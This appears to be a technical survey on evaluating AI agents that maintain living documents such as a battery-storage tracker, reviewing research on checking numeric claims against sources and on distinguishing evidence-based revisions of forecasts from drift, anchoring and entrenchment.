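|source value − printed value| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

where d is the number of decimal places in the printed number. For 4.6 GW, d is 1, so any source value from 4.55 to 4.65 GW passes. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), which describes an automated research system, instead allows a difference of 1% in tables of results. That works for measurements, but applied to an opening year of 2024 it would accept anything from 2004 to 2044. Years and counts of projects should match exactly.

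Rounding also limits how precisely an agent can calculate. If the only available figures are 4.0 and 4.6 GW, the true values could be anywhere from 3.95 to 4.05 GW and from 4.55 to 4.65 GW. Growth is then between 12.3% and 17.7%, so the agent can fairly report "about 15%", but "15.00%" would be falsely precise. The agent should calculate from unrounded values where it can, and round only the result.

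### Two wrong versions of the same update

If the operator's register gives exactly 4,000 and 4,600 MW, the correct results are

Share of peak demand = 4.6 / 50 = 9.2%

Growth = (4.6 − 4.0) / 4.0 = 15%

The share rises by 1.2 percentage points. Writing that it "rose by 1.2%" would be another error, because 9.2 is 15% more than 8.

Suppose the register also lists how much energy the batteries can store, in gigawatt-hours (GWh). A gigawatt measures how much power they can deliver at one moment. If they can run at full power for two hours, 4.6 GW of batteries store 9.2 GWh. This table shows the correct update and two faulty ones:

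| Version | Capacity in operation | Share of peak demand | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.6 GW | 9.2% | 15% |
| Changes only the first figure | 4.6 GW | 8% | Left from last year |
| Confuses GW with GWh | 9.2 GW | 18.4% | 130% |

The version that changes only the first figure could pass a check that searches the sources for each number, because 4.6 GW appears in the register and 8% appears in last year's articles. Recomputing the percentage reveals the mistake, since 4.6 GW is 8% of peak demand only if peak demand is 57.5 GW.

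Recomputing the percentages doesn't catch the version that confuses the units, because 18.4% and 130% both follow from 9.2 GW. Searching the register for the digits doesn't catch it either, because 9.2 appears there. The evaluator has to compare the units. For the same reason, the normalizing software must not convert GWh into GW unless it has the number of hours the batteries can run.

An evaluator therefore needs to compare numbers with the sources and with one another. If a passage depends on the old capacity but contains no numbers, the evaluator needs to apply the dependency test described earlier.

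### Real numbers in the wrong place

Using the wrong unit is one example of a broader problem, in which a genuine figure is used to describe the wrong thing. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues studied this problem in papers written by AI research agents. They used a public benchmark in which nine agents each tried to extend recent research on fifteen scientific problems. The benchmark's organisers had published the agents' papers along with their code, logs and result files.

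The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. After they set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors, 211 remained. Of these, 158 came from the result that the paper described and 53 did not. The agent's files contained 47 of those 53 numbers in some other role, and only 6 were nowhere to be found. Here are four of the mix-ups:

| What the paper reported | Where the number came from |
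|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline that the method was competing against |
| An average over three runs | A single run |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

The obvious automated test is to search the files for each number. In this study, 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers passed that test because they appeared somewhere in the files. These are the worst errors to let through, since a number taken from the files is often a believable size and a reviewer who searches for it will find it.

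Alfaqeeh and colleagues also changed the last digits of genuine numbers and searched again. About 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files, which makes the search seem even weaker and complicates the study's main finding. The 47 misattributed numbers are 89% of the 53 unsupported ones, and chance matches might have produced a similar split even if the agents had invented all 53. The split by itself is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely invent numbers, although some examples, such as the baseline's score, look like real mix-ups.

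The researchers' own checker also considers context by comparing the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly altered values. It certifies the number only if the words overlap enough and the true value scores higher than every altered one. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly attributed, but it certified only about half of the correctly attributed numbers in the sample.

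Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted 95% of the correctly attributed numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, the checker and the model accepted 52 in common, and 51 of those were right. An evaluator could use both and have a person check the numbers on which they disagree.

A tracker's sources contain far fewer numbers than a research agent's files, so a wrong number should be less likely to match one of them by chance. Mix-ups between neighbouring rows or similar companies are still likely. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a financial assistant that rejects any draft containing a number absent from its notes, but doesn't check that the note concerns the company the user asked about.

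### Errors in 1,440 investment memos

The largest of these studies, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), had four AI agents write memos on 30 companies for each of 12 quarters. The agents could use only official documents such as company filings and earnings releases. Software split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and checked each against the same documents.

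| Agent | Claims | Refuted | Unverified | Memos with a refuted claim | Refutations due to a wrong figure | Refutations due to wrong growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 22,757 | 1.77% | 5.19% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 17,920 | 1.28% | 10.57% | 40.6% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17,416 | 1.17% | 7.92% | 40.3% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 19,179 | 1.19% | 6.71% | 41.1% | 74.6% | 24.6% |

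All of the refuted claims from Claude and DeepSeek were wrong figures or wrong growth calculations. A third of Codex's refuted claims were instead false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. For example, a memo on the retailer Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave 0.8%.

The same memo also seems to mix quarterly and annual figures. It gives Home Depot's net sales for the quarter as $39.7 billion, but sales of building materials alone as $52.8 billion. Sales in one category can't exceed total sales, so the second figure is presumably for the full year. An evaluator could catch this without opening any sources.

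Fewer than 2% of claims were refuted, yet about four in ten memos contained at least one of them. If each of n claims had the same independent chance p of being refuted, the chance of at least one in a memo would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Codex, which made 63 claims per memo, the formula gives 68%, far above the actual 37%. Its errors were concentrated in fewer memos, and 25 memos had six or more errors. For the other agents, the formula gives 43% to 47%, fairly close to the actual rates. A tracker with 40 claims and a refuted share of 1.2% would have a 38% chance of containing at least one error. The evaluator should therefore report the share of versions with an error as well as the share of claims.

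### Why refuted and unverified claims need separate counts

Luo and colleagues call a claim refuted only if evidence about the same company, period, measure and unit directly contradicts it. They call it unverified if the documents don't show whether it is true. In the tracker, "4.9 GW in operation" is refuted if the register gives 4.6 GW for the same date, and unverified if the register is offline and no saved copy exists.

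Counting unverified numbers as false would penalise agents for the checker's limits. In the final test by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, their checker did not verify 31 numbers, but human labellers traced 19 of them to the right result.

Ignoring unverified claims is also risky. Some of the memos treated events after the end of the quarter as established facts. The quarter's documents couldn't contradict these claims, so the software could label them unverified even when the memo's whole outlook depended on them. An evaluator checking a tracker should look for another source for each important unverified number.

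The shares of claims that the software refuted probably underestimate the total error rates. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 refutations, but the published paper has blank placeholders where the results of its audit of "verified" claims should be, so we don't know how many wrong figures the software passed. The software also labelled 27% to 42% of claims as only partially verified.

### Comparing numbers with cited pages: Nomad

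Nomad is a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports on what it finds. To evaluate these reports, Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, use a rule-based measure called numeric grounding. Software extracts every number, normalizes it (turning $1.5M into 1500000, for example) and searches for it, starting with the nearest citation:

| Where the software finds the number | Score |
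|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence or table row | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, when the sentence has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, when the sentence cites a different one | 0.4 |
| Only in earlier sections of the report or the agent's working notes | 0.5 |
| Nowhere, although the cited pages are readable | 0 |

The score for a report is the average over its numbers. This method takes few resources and catches many invented figures and misplaced citations, but it doesn't check what the number describes. Jia and colleagues give the example of a report that states revenue grew 15% but cites a page showing 15% growth in the number of users. They rely on a separate LLM judge for such cases.

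The method has two further drawbacks for a living document. A correct figure calculated from other numbers may not appear in any source, so the tracker's 15% growth could score 0. The method also gives half marks for repeating an earlier section, so an outdated 8% would earn them if it were still there.

The results also depend heavily on how the evaluator combines them. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had a higher average score than Nomad in three of four comparisons, scoring 65 to 78 out of 100 against Nomad's 60 to 68. By simple count, however, Nomad grounded 76% to 84% of its numbers and o3-deep-research only 22% to 33%. Giving scores for partial support seems to make too little difference to explain this reversal. A few reports full of ungrounded numbers could dominate the count but barely affect an average that gives every report equal weight, though this is a guess.

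### Comparing numbers with structured records: Proof-Carrying Numbers

In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes checking each number against a database record just before the reader sees it. The record contains an indicator, a country or other subject, a date, a value, a unit and details such as the dataset's version. The language model attaches the record's identifier to the number it writes. Separate software then compares the number with the record and displays a "verified" mark only if they match. A number without an identifier appears without a mark, and one that fails the comparison gets a warning.

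The data provider or developer chooses the tolerance. A drug dose might have to match exactly, while economic growth might only have to match to one decimal place. The display software decides whether a number gets the mark, so the model can't add it.

This catches miscopied values and makes unchecked ones visible. But it doesn't check whether the model chose the right record. If the sentence is about capacity under construction and the model attaches the record for capacity in operation, the number can pass. Solatorio emphasises that the mark also doesn't show that the data is correct or that the reasoning around it is sound. The method is of little use if the model leaves most numbers untagged.

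The rounding rule is also flawed because it rounds both the printed number and the record's value before comparing them. If the policy allows whole numbers, a printed 5.4 GW would match a record of 4.6 GW, because both round to 5. Rounding only the record's value, to the precision of the printed number, avoids this.

### Comparing numbers with one another: FinVerBench

Some numbers can be checked without consulting a source, and two tools from psychology did this long before AI agents wrote reports. Statcheck recomputes a paper's p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. In a check of about 250,000 p-values, it found that roughly half of the papers had at least one inconsistency. GRIM looks for averages that are impossible given the number of people or items. For example, four regions can't have an average of 2.4 batteries each, because the total would be 9.6, and the nearest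 whole totals, 9 and 10, give averages of 2.25 and 2.5.

*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tests this kind of checking on company accounts. It takes the balance sheets, income statements and cash flow statements of 43 large US companies and alters one number at a time, mostly by 0.5% to 20%.

A program that checked 15 accounting relationships raised no false alarms on the unaltered accounts, but caught only 52.8% of the errors. It found every mismatch between two statements, 31% of the sums that didn't add up and 14% of the inconsistencies between years. At its strictest setting, the size of an error made almost no difference to whether the program caught it, because it caught any error in a relationship it checked and missed the rest.

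Language models had the opposite problem. In nine of fourteen model runs, they flagged 95% to 100% of the unaltered accounts as wrong. GPT-4.1 usually did its sums correctly but treated the listed items as complete. For the technology company Cisco, it added cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged an error because the accounts gave current assets as $35.0 billion. The accounts didn't list the other current assets. The instructions may have encouraged such mistakes by listing simplified sums to check.

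A judge could easily raise the same false alarm about a battery tracker. If the tracker's table shows only the ten largest projects but its total covers every project, the rows shouldn't add up to the total. The evaluator should state which sums must match, and test the judge on some correct documents to see how often it wrongly reports an error.

The format of the planted errors also affects how many a model catches. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms, but some were easy to spot because they had decimals in a statement otherwise in whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures like the rest of the accounts, the model caught only 79%.

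The three approaches have different blind spots:

| Approach | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nomad's numeric grounding | Numbers that no cited page contains, and some misplaced citations | Real numbers attached to the wrong subject |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | Values that differ from their record | Untagged numbers and wrongly chosen records |
| FinVerBench's accounting rules | Figures that break a known relationship | Errors that leave every checked relationship intact |

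### Recalculating after every edit

Nguyen and Bagci's PaperAnchor recomputes each number and links it to its source. For each number, the writing agent adds a short program that calculates the unrounded value from the original data. Software runs the program and alerts the agent if the result doesn't round to the printed number.

In the tracker, the program that calculates the share would divide capacity by peak demand, reading both from the saved sources. When capacity reaches 4.6 GW, the program returns 9.2%, which shows that an 8% left in the text is out of date. A check limited to the numbers the agent has just edited would miss the old figure. By default, PaperAnchor runs a full check after every edit.

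In the sample of 300 numbers, this method caught 12 of the 13 errors that both auditing models agreed on, while a lookup of stored values caught one. It also flagged 24 of 193 correct numbers. It can't catch a program that calculates a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. For example, the agent that counted 14 data series wrote a program that also counted 14.

Nguyen and Bagci also planted 138 errors in 24 papers and had agents revise the papers. With no check, about 3.1 errors per paper remained. When their main agent could choose whether to run the checker, 3.0 remained. Running it automatically after every edit left none, even when they instructed the agent not to weaken the paper's main results.

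These errors were in numbers that already had a correct program, so the result shows how well the method protects existing figures, which is much of the work in a living document. It is weaker evidence about new figures, for which the agent must also write the program. The agents also added fewer numbers, about 13 per paper instead of 31. A tracker's sources are often web pages, so the software must first extract the right value and unit from the text.

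### When official figures change

Two correct figures can produce a false comparison. Statistical agencies revise their data as more complete returns arrive, and sometimes change what they count.

Suppose the operator finds a metering error and lowers peak demand for both years from 50 to 48 GW. This year's share becomes 4.6/48, or 9.6%. An agent that compares 9.6% with the 8% in the previous version will report a rise of 1.6 points. On the revised data, last year's share was 8.3%, so the rise is about 1.3 points.

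This mistake is especially likely in living documents, because the agent can copy last year's figure from the previous version. An agent writing a new report would be more likely to take both years' figures from the same dataset.

A changed definition can do more damage. Suppose the operator used to count batteries of at least 50 MW and now counts those of at least 10 MW:

| Figures compared | Last year | This year | Growth |
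|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition in both years | 4.0 GW | 4.3 GW | 7.5% |
| New definition in both years | 4.3 GW | 4.6 GW | 7.0% |
| Old definition, then new | 4.0 GW | 4.6 GW | 15% |

The 4.0 and 4.6 GW figures each come from a sound official source, and the arithmetic is right, but the claim of 15% growth is false. Half of the increase comes from small batteries that already existed but weren't counted in the 4.0 GW figure. Checking each number separately won't reveal the problem.

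The record for each number therefore also needs the definition and the edition of the data. Solatorio's records include a field for the dataset's version, and Luo and colleagues' software compares source versions before it refutes a claim. Panda makes a related exception for accounts, where one year's closing balance should equal the next year's opening balance unless the company has restated it.

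If the agency has recalculated its earlier figures, the agent should use the new edition for both years and label the change as a revision. If it hasn't, the agent can keep both figures but should mark a break between them and give no growth rate across it.

An evaluator can test this by planting a new edition of the register that changes only last year's capacity, from 4.0 GW to 4.1 GW. The correct update raises last year's figure to 4.1 GW, lowers growth from 15% to 12.2%, and leaves this year's 4.6 GW unchanged. An agent fails if it keeps the 15% growth figure or reports the extra 0.1 GW as new batteries.

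## Telling a justified change of judgment from drift

No source can confirm the tracker's estimate of a 60% chance that the 2030 target will be met, but an evaluator can test whether the estimate changes when, and only when, it should.

### Recording a judgment with its reasons

A judgment is a statement that evidence can support or weaken but not settle. In the tracker, a judgment could be the 60% figure, a rating of government support as "moderate", a ranking of Elm as the project most likely to be late, or a conclusion that the country "will probably" meet its target. Judgments expressed in hedged wording are the easiest to overlook, because changing "will probably" to "may" weakens the judgment without changing any number.

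An LLM judge can turn such wording into numbers. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 1, the belief expressed at each stage of a model's reasoning. The ratings correlated with those of two human evaluators at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each. This agreement is good enough to detect large shifts, but probably not a change of a few points.

The evaluator also needs to know why the agent holds each judgment. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), which concerns the analysis of computer programs, suggests recording the direction, strength and source of each piece of evidence, and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. For the tracker, a record could look like this:

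| Field | Entry in May |
|---|---|
| Judgment | 60% chance that at least 1,500 MW is operating at the end of 2030 |
| Evidence for | Elm has planning permission (moderate, active) |
| Evidence against | Cedar opened two years late (weak, active) |
| What would change it | The decision on Elm's financing, due by September |
| Last change | None since January |

If the probability changes while the evidence stays the same, the evaluator should suspect drift. The agent may instead be correcting its own mistake, such as counting Elm twice, which is fine if it labels the correction. But because the agent writes the record, it can list an irrelevant article as the reason for a change it would have made anyway. Evaluators can use the record to decide which changes to investigate, but they need experiments to establish the cause.

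### Moving too far and not far enough

Leaving the probability at 60% after Elm loses its financing is also an error, and probably harms readers more than judgment drift does.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how far a probability should move. Suppose Elm's developer orders the batteries, and an expert judges that the order is twice as likely if the country will meet its target as if it won't. The odds of meeting the target then double from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 3, which raises the probability from 60% to 75%. Nobody knows the factor exactly, but if experts put it between 1.5 and 3, any new probability from 69% to 82% is defensible, while 62% is too low and 95% is too high.

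*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) pairs questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with dated news, giving 1,613 cases. Each model estimates a probability before and after seeing the news. The paper compares that change with the movement in the combined forecast of human forecasters on Metaculus over the same period.

The researchers' conclusion that models often move in the right direction, but much too little, is more favorable about direction than their figures are. When they sorted changes into up, down and still, the models matched the crowd in only 22% to 35% of cases. Asking directly which way the news should move the forecast raised the best model's result to 49%. Supplying all the news since the question opened, instead of one item, lowered that to 44%. It also made one of the larger models more likely to predict a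 rise when the crowd had stayed still.

The finding that models move too little is also uncertain, so the study is more useful for its method than for its percentages. The models answered on a ten-point scale, so they couldn't express a change from 60% to 63%. In the main test they saw a single headline and short extract, while the crowd's movement reflected everything that had happened since the question opened. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

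Other forecasting research finds errors in both directions. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models gave lower probabilities than betting markets to events that did happen, even when the market was nearly certain. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports that recent news improved some forecasts and worsened others, partly because models gave too much weight to rumours and the latest events.

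### Direct tests

Counting how often a judgment changes can't separate these errors. As *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) points out, a model may change its answer because of the evidence itself, or because of how often or in what order it appeared. The evaluator can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time:

| Test | What differs between the runs | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the update | Nothing | Chance |
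| Run a null update | Only irrelevant documents arrive | Movement without evidence |
| Reorder the evidence | The order of the same documents | Order effects |
| Hide the previous rating | Whether the agent sees its last judgment | Anchoring on the previous version |
| Add evidence of known direction | One document that clearly helps or hurts the target | Sensitivity to evidence |
| Swap the model | The model, with the same starting version and documents | The model's own contribution |

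The first step is to repeat the same update several times, because every other result must be compared with the variation between runs. For example, if five runs give 58%, 61%, 60%, 63% and 58%, their standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points.

A null update should leave the probability within that range. Over a chain of updates, however, chance errors can accumulate if the agent starts from its last answer each time. Six independent errors of 2.1 points add up to a typical deviation of about 5 points, so a fall from 60% to 52% in one chain could come from chance errors or from a consistent downward bias. Running the chain ten times distinguishes the two, because chance errors leave the final estimates on both sides of 60%, while a downward bias puts most of them below it. Both mislead readers, but averaging several estimates reduces only the chance errors.

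The evaluator also has to check that the absence of news isn't itself evidence. If the developer promised a decision on Elm's financing by September and September passes without one, the probability should likely fall, so a null update shouldn't include a missed deadline like this.

### Order and anchoring

Under Bayes' rule, the order of evidence doesn't matter. If one document doubles the odds of a claim and another divides them by three, a 60% belief becomes 50% whichever comes first. Language models don't always follow this rule. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral passages. In four of the model set-ups, the evidence moved the stated belief further when it came first. For one model, Qwen3, reasoning before answering reduced this bias by the equivalent of a move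 from 60% to just under 63%. Order effects can therefore be so small that detecting them takes many repetitions.

*Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model could end with different beliefs when it received the same observations in a different order, while a standard statistical model always ended with the same belief. To test the tracker for this, the evaluator can shuffle one month's documents but keep their publication dates visible, so the agent can still tell which report is the latest.

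Anchoring is harder to avoid in a living document because the agent normally reads its previous judgment before making a new one. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) measured a similar effect in question answering. Models that received advice after answering changed their answers 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer, and 33.2% when they couldn't. The advice was the same in both cases, so seeing the first answer made the models less likely to change it, though more changes aren't necessarily better.

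For the tracker, hiding the 60% isn't enough if the text still reads "will probably meet its target". The evaluator should remove the wording too and give the agent the full list of evidence. Another option is to plant false previous ratings. If the agent arrives at 48% after seeing a previous rating of 30%, and at 64% after seeing 80%, then

anchoring = (64 − 48) / (80 − 30) = 0.32

so about a third of the difference between the false ratings has survived. With complete evidence, the result should be close to 0.

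Miteski proposes a related check for wikis that language models maintain. The system temporarily suspends a well-established entry, reruns the queries that relied on it, and measures whether the answers get worse. An evaluator could likewise remove the tracker's paragraph on why Elm should open on time, then see whether the agent reaches the same conclusion from the sources alone.

### Known evidence and a new model

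To test sensitivity, the evaluator adds a document whose effect is obvious, such as news that Elm has secured its financing, and in a separate run adds the opposite news. Both runs are needed because an agent that raises its forecast after any news about Elm would pass the first. A weaker version of each document, such as a report that talks with a bank are going well, should produce a smaller change.

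Running the old and new models on the same version and documents shows how much of a judgment comes from the model. If the old model gives 60% and the new one 50%, with little variation between repeats, the ten-point fall comes from the change of model. The tracker should then publish both figures for one month, as a statistical agency might when it changes a definition. Otherwise readers will mistake the fall for bad news about batteries.

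### Why the next change should be unpredictable

These experiments require extra runs, but other tests use only the probabilities an agent has already published. The latter rely on a property of rational forecasts.

If the agent says 60% today but already expects to say 70% next month, it should say 70% now. It can expect to change its mind, but the possible changes should average zero. Suppose a decision on Elm's financing is due next month, and the agent would move to 75% if the bank approves and to 30% if it refuses. If approval has a two-in-three chance, the average is

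(2/3 × 75%) + (1/3 × 30%) = 60%

A large change is certain, yet today's forecast is right. In general,

E(pₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t) = pₜ

where pₜ is the probability at time t and E is the average over what might happen next. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Today's probability is one of the things known at time t, so it shouldn't help to predict the next change.

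### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues turned this into a test. Across many questions, they fit the line

Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + error

where b is the earlier belief, Δb is the change that follows, and the slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move back towards the middle. A rational forecaster should score about 0.

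The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, value-laden questions from a debating forum, and decisions on whether to accept research papers. They measured how each model's beliefs changed as it reasoned step by step under three different system prompts. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and prompt, and averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the forum questions. With a score of 0.037, two forecasts that start at 30% and 80% move about 2 points further apart with each step of reasoning, compared with about 5 points at 0.103.

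Prompting the models to think critically barely changed the average, which was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 without it. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, however, none of the 18 scores differed clearly from zero.

In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, a measure of squared error. He and colleagues conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, but a correlation across set-ups doesn't prove this, since a weaker model may be both more entrenched and less accurate. They also found no such correlation for the paper decisions.

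For a living document, the main limitation is that the models received no new evidence between the two beliefs, so the result applies better to an update with no new evidence than to one after a month full of news. An evaluator would also need many probabilities, because a regression on the tracker's single forecast would be meaningless.

The slope doesn't detect drift that moves every forecast by the same amount. If an agent lowers all its forecasts by 2 points every month, β₁ is 0 and the drift appears in β₀ instead. The evaluator should therefore report the average change along with the score.

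### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive another test from the same property. For a series of probabilities p, they define

movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% and 100%. A rational forecaster's expected movement equals their expected reduction in uncertainty, over any period and with any kind of evidence. So people who keep changing their minds should, on average, become more certain.

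The proof is short. For a single change from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed when the forecaster is at p, and p − q averages zero because q averages p, so the whole expression averages zero.

Suppose a forecast follows the path 0.50, 0.70, 0.45, 0.70, 0.50. Then

movement = 0.20² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.205

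reduction in uncertainty = 0.25 − 0.25 = 0

The forecaster has revised the forecast repeatedly and ended as uncertain as before. This looks like overreaction, but a single series of forecasts can't prove it, because the amount of movement and the reduction in uncertainty need to match only on average.

A coin example from the paper shows why. Before two tosses, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The forecaster makes no mistakes, yet the average movement is 3/16 while no single path has that value.

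The 0.205 above is also less than 0.25, the average movement of a rational forecaster who starts at 50% and follows a question until its outcome is known. Under Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, total movement on one such question would have to exceed 2.69 to reject rational updating with 95% confidence, though they suspect the true limit is about 1.3.

A forecast that moves steadily in one direction can also be rational. In another of their examples, a politician wins the election only if they avoid a gaffe until polling day. Each day without a gaffe should raise the forecast a little, and a gaffe should drop it to zero. Someone who saw only the days without a gaffe could easily mistake the rise for drift.

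### How many forecasts the movement test needs

Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when total movement across all forecasts is at least 3. A forecast that starts at 60% and ends in a known outcome has an expected movement of 0.24, so 13 such forecasts would usually be enough. If the outcomes aren't known yet, a monthly change of 3 percentage points adds only 0.0009 (0.03 squared), and the evaluator would need more than 3,300 such changes.

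A tracker is therefore much easier to test if it contains many short forecasts, such as whether Elm's developer will announce its financing by 30 September. The forecasts should depend on different events as far as possible, because twenty forecasts that all depend on one subsidy decision provide much less information than twenty separate ones.

The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the gains in certainty justified, so an agent that moves slightly too much may be no worse than a human forecaster.

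The test can't detect errors in a change that starts at 50%, because 2p − 1 is zero there. In the path above, the first jump, from 50% to 70%, adds nothing to the excess.

### Two tests on scientific decisions, corrected for noise

Both tests give misleading results when the recorded probabilities contain random errors. Suppose an agent's underlying estimate is 60%, but one month's report gives 65% by chance. The next report will probably be lower, so a high probability seems to predict a fall. This pushes the Martingale Score below zero, and the extra movement makes the agent seem to overreact.

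*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts both tests to account for this problem. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments in tasks such as improving a protein or finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. They saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. An LLM judge read each model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought each option was to be part of the best solution.

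To correct the score, the researchers use the belief from one step earlier:

M̃ = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. A random error in bₜ affects both bₜ and the change that follows it, but not bₜ₋₁. For the movement test, the researchers estimate the noise from how often consecutive changes reverse each other, then subtract it.

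They checked the corrections on a simulated agent that updated perfectly but whose beliefs they recorded with noise:

| Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martingale Score | −0.035 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Excess movement | 0.024 | −0.001 | 0 |

The uncorrected error is about as large as the average forecasting score in He and colleagues' study, so it can't be ignored. But it has the opposite sign, so noise of this kind would have reduced the entrenchment they measured, not produced it.

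After correcting for movement, Akke and colleagues found overreaction in all five models and on all six datasets where they could estimate beliefs. The models' beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as they did later. The correction also removes real overreaction that a model reverses at the next step, so the overreaction that remains is more convincing.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones on entrenchment, because He and colleagues studied models that reasoned without new evidence, whereas these models received new data at every step. An agent that maintains a tracker could both become more entrenched in its view during quiet months and overreact to news. Evaluators should therefore calculate the scores separately for null updates and for months with relevant evidence.

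### Early drift in repeated answers

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times, each with its earlier answers visible. The models received no new information, so the average probabilities should have stayed the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. First showing the model five answers it had given independently greatly reduced the drift.

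Monthly updates with new documents are a different task, and the models were small. Still, the result is a reason to examine the first few updates of a chain separately. It may also be a reason to give an agent several independent estimates from the previous month instead of one, although nobody seems to have tested this on a living document.

The answers sometimes settled without becoming more accurate. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama's accuracy was 78% when it was asked once, but only 50% based on its long run of repeated answers. Adding the five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%.

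### An agent that never changes its mind

An agent that leaves every probability at its January value passes most of these tests, including null updates, repeated updates and changes of order. Because its probabilities never change, its Martingale Score, movement and reduction in uncertainty are all zero. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test can't detect someone who ignores a piece of evidence. Akke and colleagues point out more generally that an agent can satisfy the martingale property and still perform poorly.

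*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) separates revision based on evidence from drift. Its benchmark contains 2,400 series of conversations in which a user's views on health, politics, values or products may change, and a log records when new factual information appears. The benchmark measures how well a model follows the user's beliefs, so its scores are weak evidence about the model's own judgments, but the same distinction applies to them.

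Their Evidence Sensitivity Index can be adapted to a tracker:

ESI = share of updates with relevant evidence in which the judgment changes − share of null updates in which it changes

A change counts only if it exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. If the agent changes its judgment in 8 of 10 updates with relevant evidence and 3 of 10 null updates, its ESI is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. An agent that always or never changes its judgment scores 0. The index doesn't measure the direction or size of changes, so it should be used alongside the tests with known evidence.

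The researchers' separate drift score is less useful because it multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the true change in the user's belief. When no evidence arrives, the true change should be zero, which makes the product zero and gives the model a perfect score however far it has drifted. Their finding that models which follow real changes well tend to resist drift poorly depends on this score, so it needs confirmation with a better one.

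### Scoring forecasts that resolve

Once an outcome is known, the evaluator can check accuracy directly with the Brier score. The target won't resolve until the end of 2030, which is another reason to include short-term forecasts with clear deadlines.

It helps to compare each forecast with a copy that the agent never updated. Suppose the agent gives Elm's financing 60%, 70% and 85% in three consecutive months, and the frozen copy stays at 60%:

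| Outcome | Average Brier score, updated | Average Brier score, frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Financing announced in time | 0.091 | 0.160 |
| Not announced in time | 0.524 | 0.360 |

The same updates look good or bad depending on how a single question turns out. Even with 25 independent questions, all forecast at 60%, chance alone typically shifts the average score by about 0.02. Evaluators should therefore pool forecasts over a long period before concluding that updating helped.

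Yuan and colleagues prefer to compare models with human forecasters, because scoring against the outcome penalises reasonable uncertainty. This objection is fair for a single forecast but matters much less over many, since a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Crowd forecasts are useful while questions are still open, but few people are likely to forecast one country's battery projects.

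Adding outcomes also makes the movement test stricter. If an agent keeps 20 forecasts at 60% and only 8 of the events happen, the final jumps to 0% or 100% produce an average movement of 0.28, compared with a reduction in uncertainty of 0.24. The agent no longer passes automatically, although 20 forecasts are too few for a difference of that size to be conclusive.

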